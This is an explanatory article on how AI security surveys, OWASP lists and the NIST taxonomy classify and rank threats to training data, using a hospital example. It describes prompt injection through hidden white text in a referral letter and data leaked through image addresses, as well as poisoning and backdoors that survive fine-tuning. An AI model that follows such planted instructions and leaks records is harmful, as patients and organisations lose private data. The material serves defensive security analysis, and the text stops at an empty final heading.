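# Threats to proprietary and sensitive training data: how AI security surveys classify and rank them

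## What can be lost, and how security reviews classify it

Training data is the set of examples an AI model learns from. It includes the data used in a model's initial training and any data an organisation adds later through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, often private, dataset. Training data can be proprietary, sensitive or both. It is proprietary when its value to its owner depends on others not having it, as with source code or expert-written training tasks. It is sensitive when disclosure would harm the people or organisations it describes, as with health records or login credentials.

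An organisation can lose control of proprietary or sensitive training data in several ways. An intruder or an employee may take it, or staff may send it somewhere it should not go. The finished model may repeat parts of it. A rival may steal or copy the model and so gain much of the data's value. Someone may also alter the data in place, so that the organisation can no longer rely on it. Industry polls, ranked risk lists and breach studies include all of these threats but differ on which comes first. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from how each review categorises the threats.

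Much of the vocabulary comes from two sources. The first is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The second is the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write guidance on software security. More than 170 specialists wrote OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, the opening part of a larger guide called the AI Exchange.

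### A hospital fine-tunes a model

A hospital might want an assistant to draft discharge letters and answer doctors' questions about earlier cases. It could download a general-purpose language model from a supplier and fine-tune it on ten years of patient letters.

Collecting the letters already creates a risk, because staff have to copy them out of the records system, which has permissions and access logs, into a single store where engineers can work on them. Anyone who breaks into that store and copies the letters, or walks out with a copy, commits data exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data from the systems that hold it. This takes no knowledge of AI. An intruder who can write to the store could also add invented letters that pair a common drug with a dangerous dose. This is called poisoning, which means altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The supplier's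 model may already have been poisoned before the hospital received it, because developers gather their text from all over the internet. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy web domains that a published dataset points to and replace their content. They also cite work in which hidden behaviours planted in a model survived later fine-tuning.

The hospital then pays a contractor to mark diagnoses and strike out names in the letters, so outsiders see full medical histories. Cloud Security Alliance's *Data Security within AI Environments* lists insecure annotation pipelines, the systems used for this kind of labeling, among the emerging risks. Striking out names may not make the letters anonymous, because an elderly patient with a very rare disorder can be identified from the disorder, age and admission date.

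Fine-tuning then adjusts the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The weights fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model, so the hospital now has a second thing worth stealing. Model theft means taking a model's weights or copying its abilities without permission. The weights may also encode some of the content of the letters. When a model's weights encode particular training examples, this is called memorisation, and whether a model with memorised examples "contains" its training data is disputed.

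The hospital could train with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the model. In its basic form, the limit has a single parameter, ε. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers the training data but not the model. Even a very small ε would not make the hospital's model harder to copy.

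At deployment, the engineers connect the assistant to the hospital's current records. When a doctor asks a question, software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and the documents never enter the model's weights. OWASP lists several ways this setup leaks data. The search index rarely enforces the same permissions as the system the documents came from, so a receptionist's question may bring back a psychiatric letter. Deleting a letter from the records system does not automatically delete its fragments from the index. The index also stores each fragment as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and anyone who can read the embeddings can try to reconstruct the text without querying the model.

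Once the assistant is in use on the wards, much of what goes wrong involves no attacker. A doctor pastes in a note that contains far more than the question needs. The assistant puts one patient's allergy into another patient's letter. The people who maintain the software can read the questions and answers kept in its logs. A junior doctor who finds the assistant slow uses a free public chatbot instead, which sends patient details to a company that has no contract with the hospital. This is shadow AI, the use of AI tools by staff without their organisation's approval. OWASP recommends giving staff a good approved tool as the best remedy, along with plain warnings.

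Some people, though, will question the assistant with a purpose:

- Extraction is recovering memorised training examples from a model's output, for instance by typing the opening of a letter and letting the model complete it.
- Membership inference is working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. It can do harm with no text recovered. Vassilev and colleagues give the case of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where a person's presence in the data is itself private information.
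- Model inversion is reconstructing features of training data from a model's outputs. It tends to yield a likeness of a whole class of records, such as a typical patient of one clinic, and not any single letter.
- Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. Developers do it routinely with their own models. A rival firm with an account at the hospital could do it without permission and end up with a working imitation of the assistant.

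The last danger is prompt injection, which is text supplied to a model that makes it act against its operator's instructions. The text can come from someone other than the user. For example, a referral letter from another clinic could contain a line in white type telling the hospital's assistant to email the ward's patient list to some address. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and its documents in one stream. OWASP describes three conditions for such a leak, which it calls the "lethal trifecta": the attacker's text reaches the model, the model has access to sensitive data, and the system has some means of sending data out. If the hospital's assistant cannot send email or display a link that carries data away, the patient list does not leak this way.

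### Assets and routes

These threats differ in what the hospital stands to lose and in how the loss comes about.

| Asset | Intrusion | Ordinary use | Querying the model | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data (the patient letters) | Exfiltration from the letter store or a contractor's laptop | Labellers see more than they need; staff paste letters into shadow AI | Extraction, membership inference, model inversion | Poisoning |
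| Model weights | Theft of the weight file | An engineer leaves the file in a shared folder | Distillation from the assistant's answers | A supplier or intruder changes the model itself |
| Prompts and retrieved documents | Break-in to the logs or the search index | The search returns letters that the user has no right to see | Questions that draw out hidden instructions or documents | Prompt injection; false documents in the index |
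| Outputs | Copying of stored drafts | A draft with another patient's details goes to the wrong person | Bulk collection of answers, the raw material of distillation | Wrong or harmful drafts, after tampering further up |

The first row explains some of the disagreement between reviews. OWASP illustrates this with two attacks on the same training data. An attacker can hack into the database during development, or use membership inference, which means feeding one person's record to the finished model and studying the details of its output. Reviews that count by asset put both attacks under training data, while reviews that count by technique group the hack with every other hack in the organisation and put membership inference in a small class of its own.

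Tampering differs in kind from the other three routes. Security specialists distinguish between confidentiality, which is lost when someone sees data they shouldn't, integrity, which is lost when someone alters data without permission, and availability, which is lost when people can't reach a system they need. Intrusion, careless use and probing questions mostly compromise the confidentiality of the hospital's data. Poisoned letters compromise its integrity, even if the poisoner has never read a genuine letter. A privacy regulator counting patients whose details got out would leave poisoning out of a ranking of threats to data, but a doctor who relies on the dose in a draft letter would include it.

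Prompt injection can compromise both integrity and confidentiality. The white text compromises integrity by changing how the assistant behaves, and confidentiality by causing it to leak a patient list. OWASP classifies prompt injection under the integrity of model behaviour, while Vassilev and colleagues list the kind that arrives through a document under availability, integrity and privacy. Counts of confidentiality threats based on the two documents will therefore differ, though neither document is mistaken.

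### Who reviews the threats

Polls of practitioners usually come from security vendors, consultancies and professional associations, which ask security staff what worries them or what has gone wrong at their organisation. Polls are good evidence of what those staff notice and where they expect to spend money, but weaker evidence about threats that leave no visible trace. The hospital's security officer can find use of the public chatbot in the network logs, but a membership inference attack may look like a series of ordinary questions, so the officer would have nothing to report.

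Standards agencies and volunteer bodies publish expert lists and taxonomies of threats. Some rank the threats, while others only sort them into categories. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* covers the latest edition of one such ranking. Both kinds of document can include attacks that researchers have demonstrated but no criminal is known to have tried. This helps a hospital plan ahead, but makes the documents less useful for learning what usually happens. The categories can be very broad. OWASP's "sensitive information disclosure" covers an AI application revealing confidential data by any route. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*, the project's lead, Steve Wilson, describes exposure "through model outputs or compromised systems". On that reading, the category includes both a model mentioning a patient's allergy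 in its output and an intruder stealing a log file.

Incident-response firms, insurers and researchers produce breach studies from recorded incidents, and the larger studies put a cost on each case. These studies can show that an incident happened and sometimes what it cost, but only if somebody detected and disclosed it. Some collections are also selective. OWASP's *AI Data Security* page lists quarterly round-ups of AI security incidents. The one for July to September 2026 combines selected major incidents with disclosures of exploits, and the one for the previous quarter has six selected cases. Six selected cases can illustrate how an attack unfolds, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

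### OWASP's 21 data security risks

The most detailed public list devoted to this subject is *GenAI Data Security Risks and Mitigations 2026*, a guide that OWASP (2026) published on 17 March. Its scope runs from training and fine-tuning datasets to users' prompts and the model's outputs, which covers nearly everything in the hospital example. The guide has 21 entries, but OWASP states in the project summary that "This is not a Top 10" and describes the list as a taxonomy that follows data as it moves through a system. The number 1 beside "Sensitive Data Leakage" is therefore a label rather than a rank.

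Every entry describes an attack scenario, the capabilities an attacker would need, the impact, and countermeasures in three tiers for organisations at different levels of maturity. Tags show whether a countermeasure suits buyers of AI systems, builders, or both. The hospital would have to read both sets because it downloaded a model and then trained it further. A twelve-part implementation playbook from OWASP accompanies the guide.

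The entries are spread very unevenly across the four routes when sorted by title. About ten concern ordinary use, including shadow AI, overexposure of labellers, excessive telemetry (the usage records that software sends back to its makers), prompts that share too much, and conversations that bleed from one user to another. Two are mainly about intrusion, one on the credentials of AI agents (systems that take actions for a user) and one on the databases that hold embeddings. Two more concern querying, "Inference & Data Reconstruction" and an entry on assistants that turn plain questions into database commands. "Model Exfiltration & IP Replication" fits both intrusion and querying, since its title covers both stealing a model and reproducing it. Three deal with tampering. The remaining three, on governance, legal compliance and availability, have no place in the table because they describe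 an organisation's duties or an outage rather than a way for data to escape or change.

The number of entries OWASP gives a threat reflects how it organised the countermeasures, not how often the threat occurs or how much harm it does. OWASP has ten entries for everyday leaks from ordinary use, including one for browser assistants and another for logs, because each needs a different fix. Extraction, membership inference and model inversion fit most naturally under a single entry, "Inference & Data Reconstruction", although they differ a good deal in what the attacker learns.

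### The NIST taxonomy and its different names

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative systems, which produce text or images, they name four attacker capabilities, each with a counterpart at the hospital. Someone who slips false letters into the store has "training data control", and the doctor at the keyboard has "query access". The sender of the referral letter has "resource control", and a person who can alter the weights has "model control".

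None of the four is the ability to open the letter store and read it. The taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and deliberately leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional security taxonomies. It also excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary. The break-in at the letter store and the allergy in the wrong letter are therefore both out of scope, although they are two of the most likely mishaps in the example. Their exclusion is not a judgement of their importance. The taxonomy also makes no recommendation about how much risk an organisation should accept, since that depends on the setting.

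Within its scope, the taxonomy is more detailed than OWASP's list. It gives separate identifiers to membership inference, reconstruction and data extraction. It also includes property inference, in which an attacker learns a general fact about the training set, such as the share of the hospital's letters that concern addiction, without learning about any one patient.

The names are where readers are likeliest to go astray. Specialists in conventional security would say that a stolen model is a loss of confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues call it a "privacy compromise", following the habit of their field, even when the model holds nothing about any person. The same event can carry three or four labels:

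| What happens at the hospital | Vassilev and colleagues | OWASP, AI Exchange | OWASP, 21 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets the model to repeat a training letter | Training data extraction | Disclosure in output | Inference & Data Reconstruction, or Sensitive Data Leakage |
| Someone tests whether a patient's letter was in the training data | Membership inference | Model inversion / Membership inference | Inference & Data Reconstruction |
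| A rival copies the model by questioning it | Model extraction | Model exfiltration | Model Exfiltration & IP Replication |
| An intruder takes the weight file | Left to conventional taxonomies | Direct runtime or development-time model leak | Model Exfiltration & IP Replication |
| An intruder plants false training letters | Data poisoning | Data poisoning | Data, Model & Artifact Poisoning |
| A referral letter carries hidden instructions | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | No entry under that name |

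Two of these terms are easy to misread. "Extraction" on its own usually refers to training data, while "model extraction" refers to the model, so a survey question about "extraction attacks" could draw answers about either. "Exfiltration" is more confusing, because most security staff take it to mean that files have left the organization, while the AI Exchange uses "model exfiltration" to mean harvesting a model's answers, which doesn't require moving any files.

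Sources also differ on what counts as poisoning. If someone puts a false document in the hospital's search index after training has finished, the weights do not change, and removing the document removes the problem. OWASP counts this as data poisoning of the retrieval collection. Vassilev and colleagues also call it poisoning, but treat it as a technique within indirect prompt injection. If poisoning means only altering training data, the false document is a separate problem that is easier to fix.

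OWASP has tried to reconcile the vocabularies in its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to the controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's. The mapping helps a hospital find countermeasures for a given threat, but it is less useful for comparing rankings, because categories that share a countermeasure can still differ in breadth. A poll that offers "data leakage" as one option will rank it differently from a list that divides it into ten categories, even if everyone involved agrees about the danger.

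## Which threats the surveys and ranked lists put first

Two surveys of people who build machine-learning systems, from 2020 and 2022, put poisoning first. Most polls of security staff from 2025 and 2026 put data exposure first, often by a wide margin. OWASP has ranked prompt injection first in all three editions of its list for applications built on language models. None of them puts model theft or membership inference first. Organisations use AI differently now than in 2020, which explains some of the change, but the pollsters also surveyed different groups and asked them different questions.

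### Surveys of machine-learning teams

*Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) is based on a Microsoft team's interviews with 28 organisations. At each one, the team spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in fields such as cybersecurity, health care, government and banking. The interviewers went through a list of eleven attacks and asked each organisation to choose the one that would affect it most.

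Poisoning got 10 votes and model stealing 6. Model inversion and backdoors got 4 each, membership inference 3 and adversarial examples 2. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes a model misbehave only when a particular pattern appears in its input. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a trained model give the wrong answer, without changing the training data. The other five attacks got no votes, including one in which a malicious supplier recovers its customer's training data.

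These counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations. An organisation may have voted twice, or one count may be wrong. Poisoning leads by four votes, so it would stay first if one vote were moved or removed, but the order of the attacks with three or four votes could change.

Kumar and colleagues also write that organisations care most about attacks that could breach privacy, which seems inconsistent with their own counts. The two attacks that reveal something about training data, model inversion and membership inference, together received 7 votes, compared with 14 for poisoning and backdoors combined. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning may be prominent because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016. One financial technology firm mentioned Tay when explaining its worry about bad recommendations.

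The list's eleven options covered only deliberate attacks on machine learning. They did not include spearphishing (sending a deceptive message to a chosen person), copying a database, or pasting a customer's file into the wrong tool. Yet one security analyst told the interviewers, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box", and called attacks on models futuristic. Only 5 of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, so many were choosing among threats they knew little about.

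In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues used a larger sample and let respondents judge every attack separately. Their 139 participants were mostly machine-learning engineers, researchers and data scientists, and worked for organisations in at least 26 countries. The questionnaire described each attack in two sentences without naming it. Participants rated each attack's relevance to their work on a four-point scale from "irrelevant" to "very relevant", then explained the rating in their own words.

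| Attack | Votes in Kumar and colleagues | Average rating in Grosse and colleagues | Commonest reason for concern | Commonest reason for little concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 | 2.37 | Relevant to the application (10 replies) | Outsiders have no access to the data (14) |
| Adversarial examples, or evasion | 2 | 1.99 | Harm to the model's performance (11) | Attacker has no access to the data (11) |
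| Backdoors | 4 | 1.76 | Not analysed | Not analysed |
| Membership inference | 3 | 1.71 | Data breach (21) | Not relevant to the use case (10) |
| Model stealing | 6 | 1.71 | Lost intellectual property (8) | Not relevant to the use case (13) |
| Model inversion | 4 | Not asked | | |

Both studies rank poisoning first, but the second gives the first less support than it appears to, because every participant saw the attacks in the same order: poisoning, evasion, backdoors, a made-up attack that served as a check, membership inference and model stealing. Without the made-up attack, the averages decline in exactly that order, with the last two tied. Grosse and colleagues suspect that participants were getting tired, though they also allow that poisoning may really be the attack people fear most. The differences among the other four attacks are too small to rank them.

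The averages also include values that Grosse and colleagues assigned to replies without a rating on the four-point scale. The made-up attack averaged 0.26 with a standard deviation of 1.85, which is possible only if some of the assigned values were negative. A low average can therefore mean that people thought an attack was irrelevant or that they couldn't judge it.

In their written reasons, people worried about membership inference because they saw it as a data breach, and one called the possibility of de-anonymising data a concern that could hardly be overstated. Those who dismissed it often held no sensitive data. People who worried about model stealing mentioned lost intellectual property, general harm to the business (5 replies), a competitor's profit (5) and financial loss (4). Seven of those who dismissed it said outsiders could not query their model, and three said they replaced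 their models too often for a copy to be worth much.

By this reasoning, the hospital's engineers would probably worry more than average about membership inference and less about poisoned letters, since the letters come from the hospital's own records. Grosse and colleagues tested whether participants in health care rated membership inference higher than other participants did and found no significant difference. However, they had only 18 participants in health care and say the sample may have been too small to reveal one.

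At the start of the questionnaire, before describing any attack, Grosse and colleagues asked participants for the most pressing security challenges in their daily work with AI. The largest group of answers, with 52 mentions, concerned data: leaks, data security in general, sensitive records, and the difficulty of sharing data safely. Conventional security, such as access control, had 35 mentions, and attacks on machine learning had 21, of which 7 were poisoning and 1 was model stealing. Some of the data answers, such as "data security", could refer to almost any threat, but participants seldom named poisoning themselves before rating it highest from a list.

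### Polls of security staff

The recent polls look more like the answers to that open question. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 34% of respondents named data leaks as their leading concern about generative AI, up from 22% in 2025. Over the same year, the share naming the advance of "adversarial capabilities" (attackers' own use of AI) fell from 47% to 29%. Both options appear in both years, so this is better evidence of a real change of opinion than a comparison between two different polls. The share of organisations that assess the security of their AI tools also rose, from 37% to 64%, and organisations that check their tools are more likely to discover data leaks.

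Darktrace, a company that sells AI-based security software, published a fuller list of worries. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), respondents could choose several of eight concerns about AI in their organisation:

- exposure of sensitive data, 61%
- potential violations of data security and privacy requirements, 56%
- misuse of AI tools, 51%
- software vulnerabilities in AI tools, 49%
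- unauthorised access to AI tools, 39%
- risks to model integrity, such as poisoning, 34%
- supply chain risks, 23%
- shadow AI, 19%

The order of concerns varied by country. More than 70% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Brazil were concerned about exposure of sensitive data, while those in Italy and the United Arab Emirates worried more about breaking regulations.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security, has run two relevant polls. The first collected 300 responses from IT and security professionals in the summer of 2025. *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports that 52% named data exposure as their top security concern, 16% regulatory compliance, 12% compromised model integrity and 10% data poisoning.

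The Alliance takes these figures as a sign that organisations treat AI security as an extension of privacy work and overlook threats specific to AI. But respondents may instead have weighed poisoning and decided that exposure was more likely. Results from Grosse and colleagues give the Alliance's view some support. Their 40 participants with training in attacks on machine learning took these attacks more seriously than the rest did, rating membership inference at 2.40 on average against 1.42, and model stealing at 2.35 against 1.44. However, people who are already worried may also be more likely to seek training.

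The second poll, which covered financial services, is the most useful here because it separates leaks through everyday use from leaks by a trained model. The Cloud Security Alliance collected 340 responses between January and March 2026 for its *2026 Industry Survey Report* (2026), which asked for the three greatest security risks in using AI. Leakage of sensitive data through prompts, files, chat history or other means came first at 61%, followed by excessive permissions for AI agents and tools at 33% and theft or unauthorised access through retrieval tools at 27%. Disclosure through the model's own behaviour, which includes leaked training data and inference attacks, received 23%. Prompt injection received 19%, poisoning 10% and model theft 3%.

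Respondents in finance named everyday leakage more than two and a half times as often as disclosure by the model. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the phrase "other means" makes the leading option so broad that a bank officer worried about a chatbot reproducing its training records could reasonably have ticked either. The Alliance's example, however, is of everyday leakage. Staff who didn't know the company's AI policy put customer records into a public chatbot to reconcile them, and the security team soon noticed.

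The other polls make no such division. When a security officer tells Darktrace that exposure of sensitive data is a concern, the data could be the examples a model was trained on, a file someone pasted into a model, or a document in a search index. High figures for data exposure are therefore good evidence that security staff worry about AI and data together, but much weaker evidence that they worry about training data in particular.

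The largest of the polls is Thales' *2026 Data Threat Report* (2026). Thales, a French defence and technology group that sells encryption products, commissioned it from S&P Global Market Intelligence 451 Research, which surveyed 3,120 security and IT managers in 20 countries. Respondents ranked their top three sources of AI risk from eight broad categories. "Ecosystem changes", meaning the speed at which AI products and suppliers change, was in the top three for 70%, and "trust" for 58%. "Confidentiality", the category that covers data exposure, was third at 46%, though Thales reports 51% for financial services in its edition for that industry. Asked about attacks, respondents reported the greatest growth in those aimed at exposing sensitive data.

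### OWASP's Top 10 by edition

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks to software built on large language models (LLMs), and its main readers are the developers of that software. OWASP (2026) published the third edition in August 2026. The table tracks the entries that matter most for data.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6th | 2nd | 2nd |
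| Supply chain | 5th | 3rd | 4th |
| Poisoning | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
| Excessive agency | 8th | 6th | 3rd |
| System prompt leakage (2025), hidden context exposure (2026) | No entry | 7th | 8th |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | No entry | 8th | 9th |
| Model theft | 10th | Absorbed into unbounded consumption (10th) | Still within unbounded consumption (6th) |

Sensitive information disclosure rose the most among the data threats. OWASP's Steve Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine that developers often assume a language model will protect private data, and that repeated incidents had proved them wrong. The 2025 edition also added two entries that partly concern disclosure, one on secrets in the hidden instructions that steer a model and one on weaknesses in the databases that hold embeddings.

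Poisoning has slipped one place with each edition, even though OWASP widened the category from "training data poisoning" to "data and model poisoning" in 2025 (The Cyber Panel, 2025). The latest drop came mainly because excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third and pushed supply chain risks and poisoning down a place each. SC Media links the greater concern about agency to the spread of AI agents that can reach outside tools and data.

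Model theft is harder to follow. It ranked last on the 2023 list, according to the comparison in *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes it as dropped from the 2025 edition, while The Cyber Panel describes it as folded into a broader category. It lost its own heading, but part of the threat remained under unbounded consumption, which covers users who make so many requests that costs soar, the service fails, or they collect enough answers to copy the model. Breaking in and copying the weight file requires no such requests, so it fits poorly in that category. Unbounded consumption then rose from tenth to sixth in 2026, but the rise can't be attributed to model theft, because runaway bills alone could explain it.

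A Top 10 list gives only the order of the risks, so readers can't tell how far disclosure ranked behind prompt injection. The two also overlap, since prompt injection is a method of attack and disclosure is one possible result. The hospital's referral letter with hidden instructions belongs under both. OWASP ranked prompt injection above disclosure in 2026 even though recorded cases are few, according to the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

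### How the questions shape the answers

The surveys differ in almost every way that could affect their results. The percentages for Kumar and colleagues are shares of the 29 published votes.

| Survey | Choices allowed | Data exposure | Tampering | Model theft | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | One | 24% (model inversion and membership inference) | 48% (poisoning and backdoors) | 21% | Microsoft employed the researchers |
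| Darktrace | Several | 61% | 34% (model integrity) | Not offered | Darktrace |
| Cloud Security Alliance, general | One top concern | 52% | 12% (model integrity), 10% (poisoning) | No figure | Google |
| Cloud Security Alliance, finance | Three | 61% | 10% (poisoning) | 3% | Anjuna |
| Thales | Three, ranked | 46% (confidentiality) | No separate option | No separate option | Thales |

The number of threats a survey lets each respondent choose can turn a narrow lead into a large one. Suppose 100 security officers answer a poll. Forty worry most about data exposure, 35 about poisoning and 25 about model theft, and everyone who doesn't put exposure first puts it second. With one choice each, exposure leads poisoning by 40 to 35. With two choices each, all 100 name exposure and at most 75 name poisoning, although nobody has changed their mind. Allowing several choices favors threats that most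 people consider fairly serious over those that a minority considers the worst.

This can't fully explain why data exposure leads the recent polls, because data exposure also leads the Alliance's general survey, where respondents gave a single top concern. But it does make the 3% for model theft in finance hard to interpret. The finance survey had at least fourteen options, and a respondent who considered model theft the fourth-greatest risk would not have counted toward that 3%. Banks had models to steal, since 44% reported active or advanced use of AI they had developed in-house, but they may value their customers' records more. One retailer in the study by Kumar and colleagues had the opposite priority, because it feared that someone would reverse-engineer its proprietary algorithm.

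The breadth of the options matters as much as their number. "Exposure of sensitive data" is an outcome that dozens of mishaps can cause, while "poisoning" is one kind of attack. In the Darktrace poll, exposure of sensitive data came first and shadow AI came last at 19%, yet pasting records into an unapproved chatbot is a clear example of both. A security officer worried about this could have ticked exposure, privacy violations, misuse of AI tools or shadow AI, so the low figure for shadow AI doesn't mean that respondents think it harmless.

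A threat can rank first only if the survey lists it. Kumar and colleagues left out break-ins and careless staff, and Darktrace left out model theft, so we can't tell from their results how respondents would have ranked those threats. For the same reason, the absence of model theft from most recent polls is not evidence that security staff dismiss it.

A survey's ranking may also depend on whether its respondents build their own models or use a supplier's. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, 18 of the 28 organisations built their own, so they could lose both the training data and the model. The other 10 used machine learning services from suppliers such as Microsoft and Google. Suppliers' models are common in the recent polls too. In the Cloud Security Alliance's general survey, 70% of organisations used OpenAI's GPT models and 48% used Google's Gemini. A company that rents a chatbot has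 no weight file to steal, and if someone poisons the model's training data, the supplier has to find and fix the problem. But the company can lose whatever its staff type in. Its security officer would be right to rank data exposure first, and the supplier's security officer might be equally right to rank model theft first.

None of the surveys focused on companies that train large models or sell training data. Kumar and colleagues excluded start-ups, and only 2 of their 28 organisations built machine-learning systems from scratch. Thales excluded organisations with annual revenue under $100 million. The opinions of firms whose main asset is proprietary training data are therefore the hardest to find in these results.

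Most of the funders have something to sell. Google paid for the general Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped write the questions. Anjuna sponsored the finance survey, and the report recommends Anjuna's product, confidential computing, several times. This technology uses special hardware to protect data while software processes it. Thales sells encryption, and its report calls encryption mandatory. There is no sign that any of these funders altered the answers, and the World Economic Forum, which has no security product to sell, also found that data leaks ranked first. Sponsors have more influence over the options respondents see and the result chosen as the headline.

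### Thales' 61% and 70%

Publicity for the 2026 Thales survey gives two different figures for what appears to be one finding, that AI is the top risk to data security, but neither figure measures whether it is.

In its summary of the results, Thales (2026) states that 61% of organisations report attackers targeting their AI applications, with sensitive data as the leading target, and that 70% of respondents ranked rapid change in the AI ecosystem among their top three AI risks. The press release, *AI: the New Insider Threat Facing Organizations* (2026), instead gives 70% as the share of organisations that consider AI itself their top data security risk. The copy that Thales distributed through Business Wire gives 70% for this claim in the headline and 61% in the text.

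Other writers then had to choose which figure to use for the claim that AI is the top risk. Moore (2026) chose the 61% in *AI Emerges as the New Insider Threat*, a post by a Thales vice-president, and used the 70% for the pace of change. Salivio (2026) made the same choice in *AI emerges as the leading global data security threat*, a news story published five days earlier. Biometric Update's *Thales warns AI ecosystems could become new insider threat without stronger governance* kept to the survey's wording.

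| Where the figures appear | Meaning given to 61% | Meaning given to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Thales, summary of results | Attackers target the organisation's AI applications | Pace of change is a top AI risk |
| Thales, release on its own site | Not used | AI is the top data security risk |
| Thales, release on Business Wire | AI is the top data security risk | AI is the top data security risk |
| Moore | AI is the top data security risk | Pace of change is the greatest security challenge |
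| Salivio | AI is the top data security threat | Pace of change is the main AI security risk |
| Biometric Update | Attackers target AI applications | Pace of change is top of mind |

All eight headings in the question behind the 70% were AI risks, so the result could not show that AI is the top risk to data. Respondents could not say that stolen passwords or misconfigured servers worried them more. A year earlier, Thales reported a nearly identical figure under a more accurate headline, which named AI's fast-moving ecosystem as the top security risk related to generative AI.

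"AI risk" can also mean attackers' use of AI rather than threats to an organisation's own AI systems. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey that Thales sponsored, 47% of respondents named advanced, AI-driven threats as the top risk to unstructured data such as documents and emails. They were worried about criminals using AI, which has no direct bearing on whether a model leaks its training data.

One question in the 2026 Thales survey compared AI applications with other targets of cyberattacks, such as cloud storage, internal networks and user credentials. When asked for the top three targets, 35% of respondents included cloud storage, which ranked first, and about 19% included AI applications, which ranked seventh.

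## The case for ranking ordinary leaks and break-ins first

Most corporate security leaders expect AI data to be leaked or stolen in the same ways as other data. Someone sends a file to the wrong place, an account has more access than it should, or hackers break into a supplier. On this view, AI has increased the number of places where data is stored, but a thief still doesn't need to know how a model works.

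The strongest argument for this ranking is that stealing a stored file takes less effort than extracting the same record from a model, so an attacker with a choice would go for the file. Suppose someone wants one patient's discharge letter from a hospital that fine-tuned its own model. An attacker can get it from the model only if the letter was in the training data and the model memorised it. The attacker must then extract it and distinguish it from the convincing letters the model makes up. Getting it from the letter store may take only one working password, which also opens every other letter, complete and perhaps with the names still in. The letters also exist in more places than the model does, including the records system, the training store, the labelling contractor's laptop and the search index.

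### Leaks through everyday use

When a doctor pastes a case note into an unapproved chatbot, the provider stores the text under its own terms. The hospital can't see who reads it or make sure the provider deletes it, and the hospital's logs may record only that the doctor visited a website.

In spring 2023, employees in Samsung's semiconductor division pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT to have errors fixed, and one pasted in the record of an internal meeting to have it turned into minutes. Samsung lost control of the code when employees submitted it, although nobody had broken in and there is no public evidence that a model ever output it. That May, Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices, worried that it could not easily retrieve or delete what staff had sent to outside servers.

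SC Media's *OWASP's playbook for preventing AI data leaks* attributes a large share of leaks from generative AI to well-meaning people like these but gives no figure.

Staff can also expose data by connecting an AI tool to a work account. The connection creates a token that lets the tool act for the employee without asking for a password each time. Anyone who steals the token can do the same. In April 2026, intruders who had compromised an AI tool called Context.ai used an employee's token to get into Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. RH-ISAC's *Vercel Discloses Unauthorized Access to Internal Systems; ShinyHunters Claims Responsibility* describes an alleged offer to sell the stolen data for $2 million. According to Trend Micro, Vercel had not encrypted the stored credentials that it classed as non-sensitive, so anyone with internal access could read them. Approving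 the tool would not have prevented this, so shadow AI is not the whole problem.

An assistant that searches an organisation's own documents can leak them to colleagues, as when the receptionist's question retrieves a psychiatric letter. This can happen when engineers build the search index with an account that can read everything. The software then picks the fragments closest in meaning to the question, whoever is asking. The model works them into a fluent answer, and the user may not notice which file they came from.

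Checking permissions doesn't help if the permissions are wrong. A folder that someone once opened to all staff does little harm while people have to know where to look, but an AI assistant can search every such folder at once. SC Media reports that OWASP advises organisations to treat a language model as a semi-trusted user, much like a junior employee, and to block its access in the system itself. Telling the model in its prompt to keep personnel files secret is weaker protection, because the model still receives the files and may not follow the instruction.

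Prompt injection lets an outsider exploit the same broad access. Even an assistant that can't send email may leak data if it can display images. The attacker uses hidden instructions to make it add a patient's details to the address of an image in its answer. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends the full address, including those details, to the attacker's server, and the user may see only a missing picture.

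Prompt injection supports the security leaders' case less clearly than pasting or poor permissions do, because the attacker manipulates the model. But the attacker never touches the weights or the training data, and can steal only what the assistant can read and send. The remedy is therefore mostly the conventional one of limiting what each account can do.

### The Mercor breach

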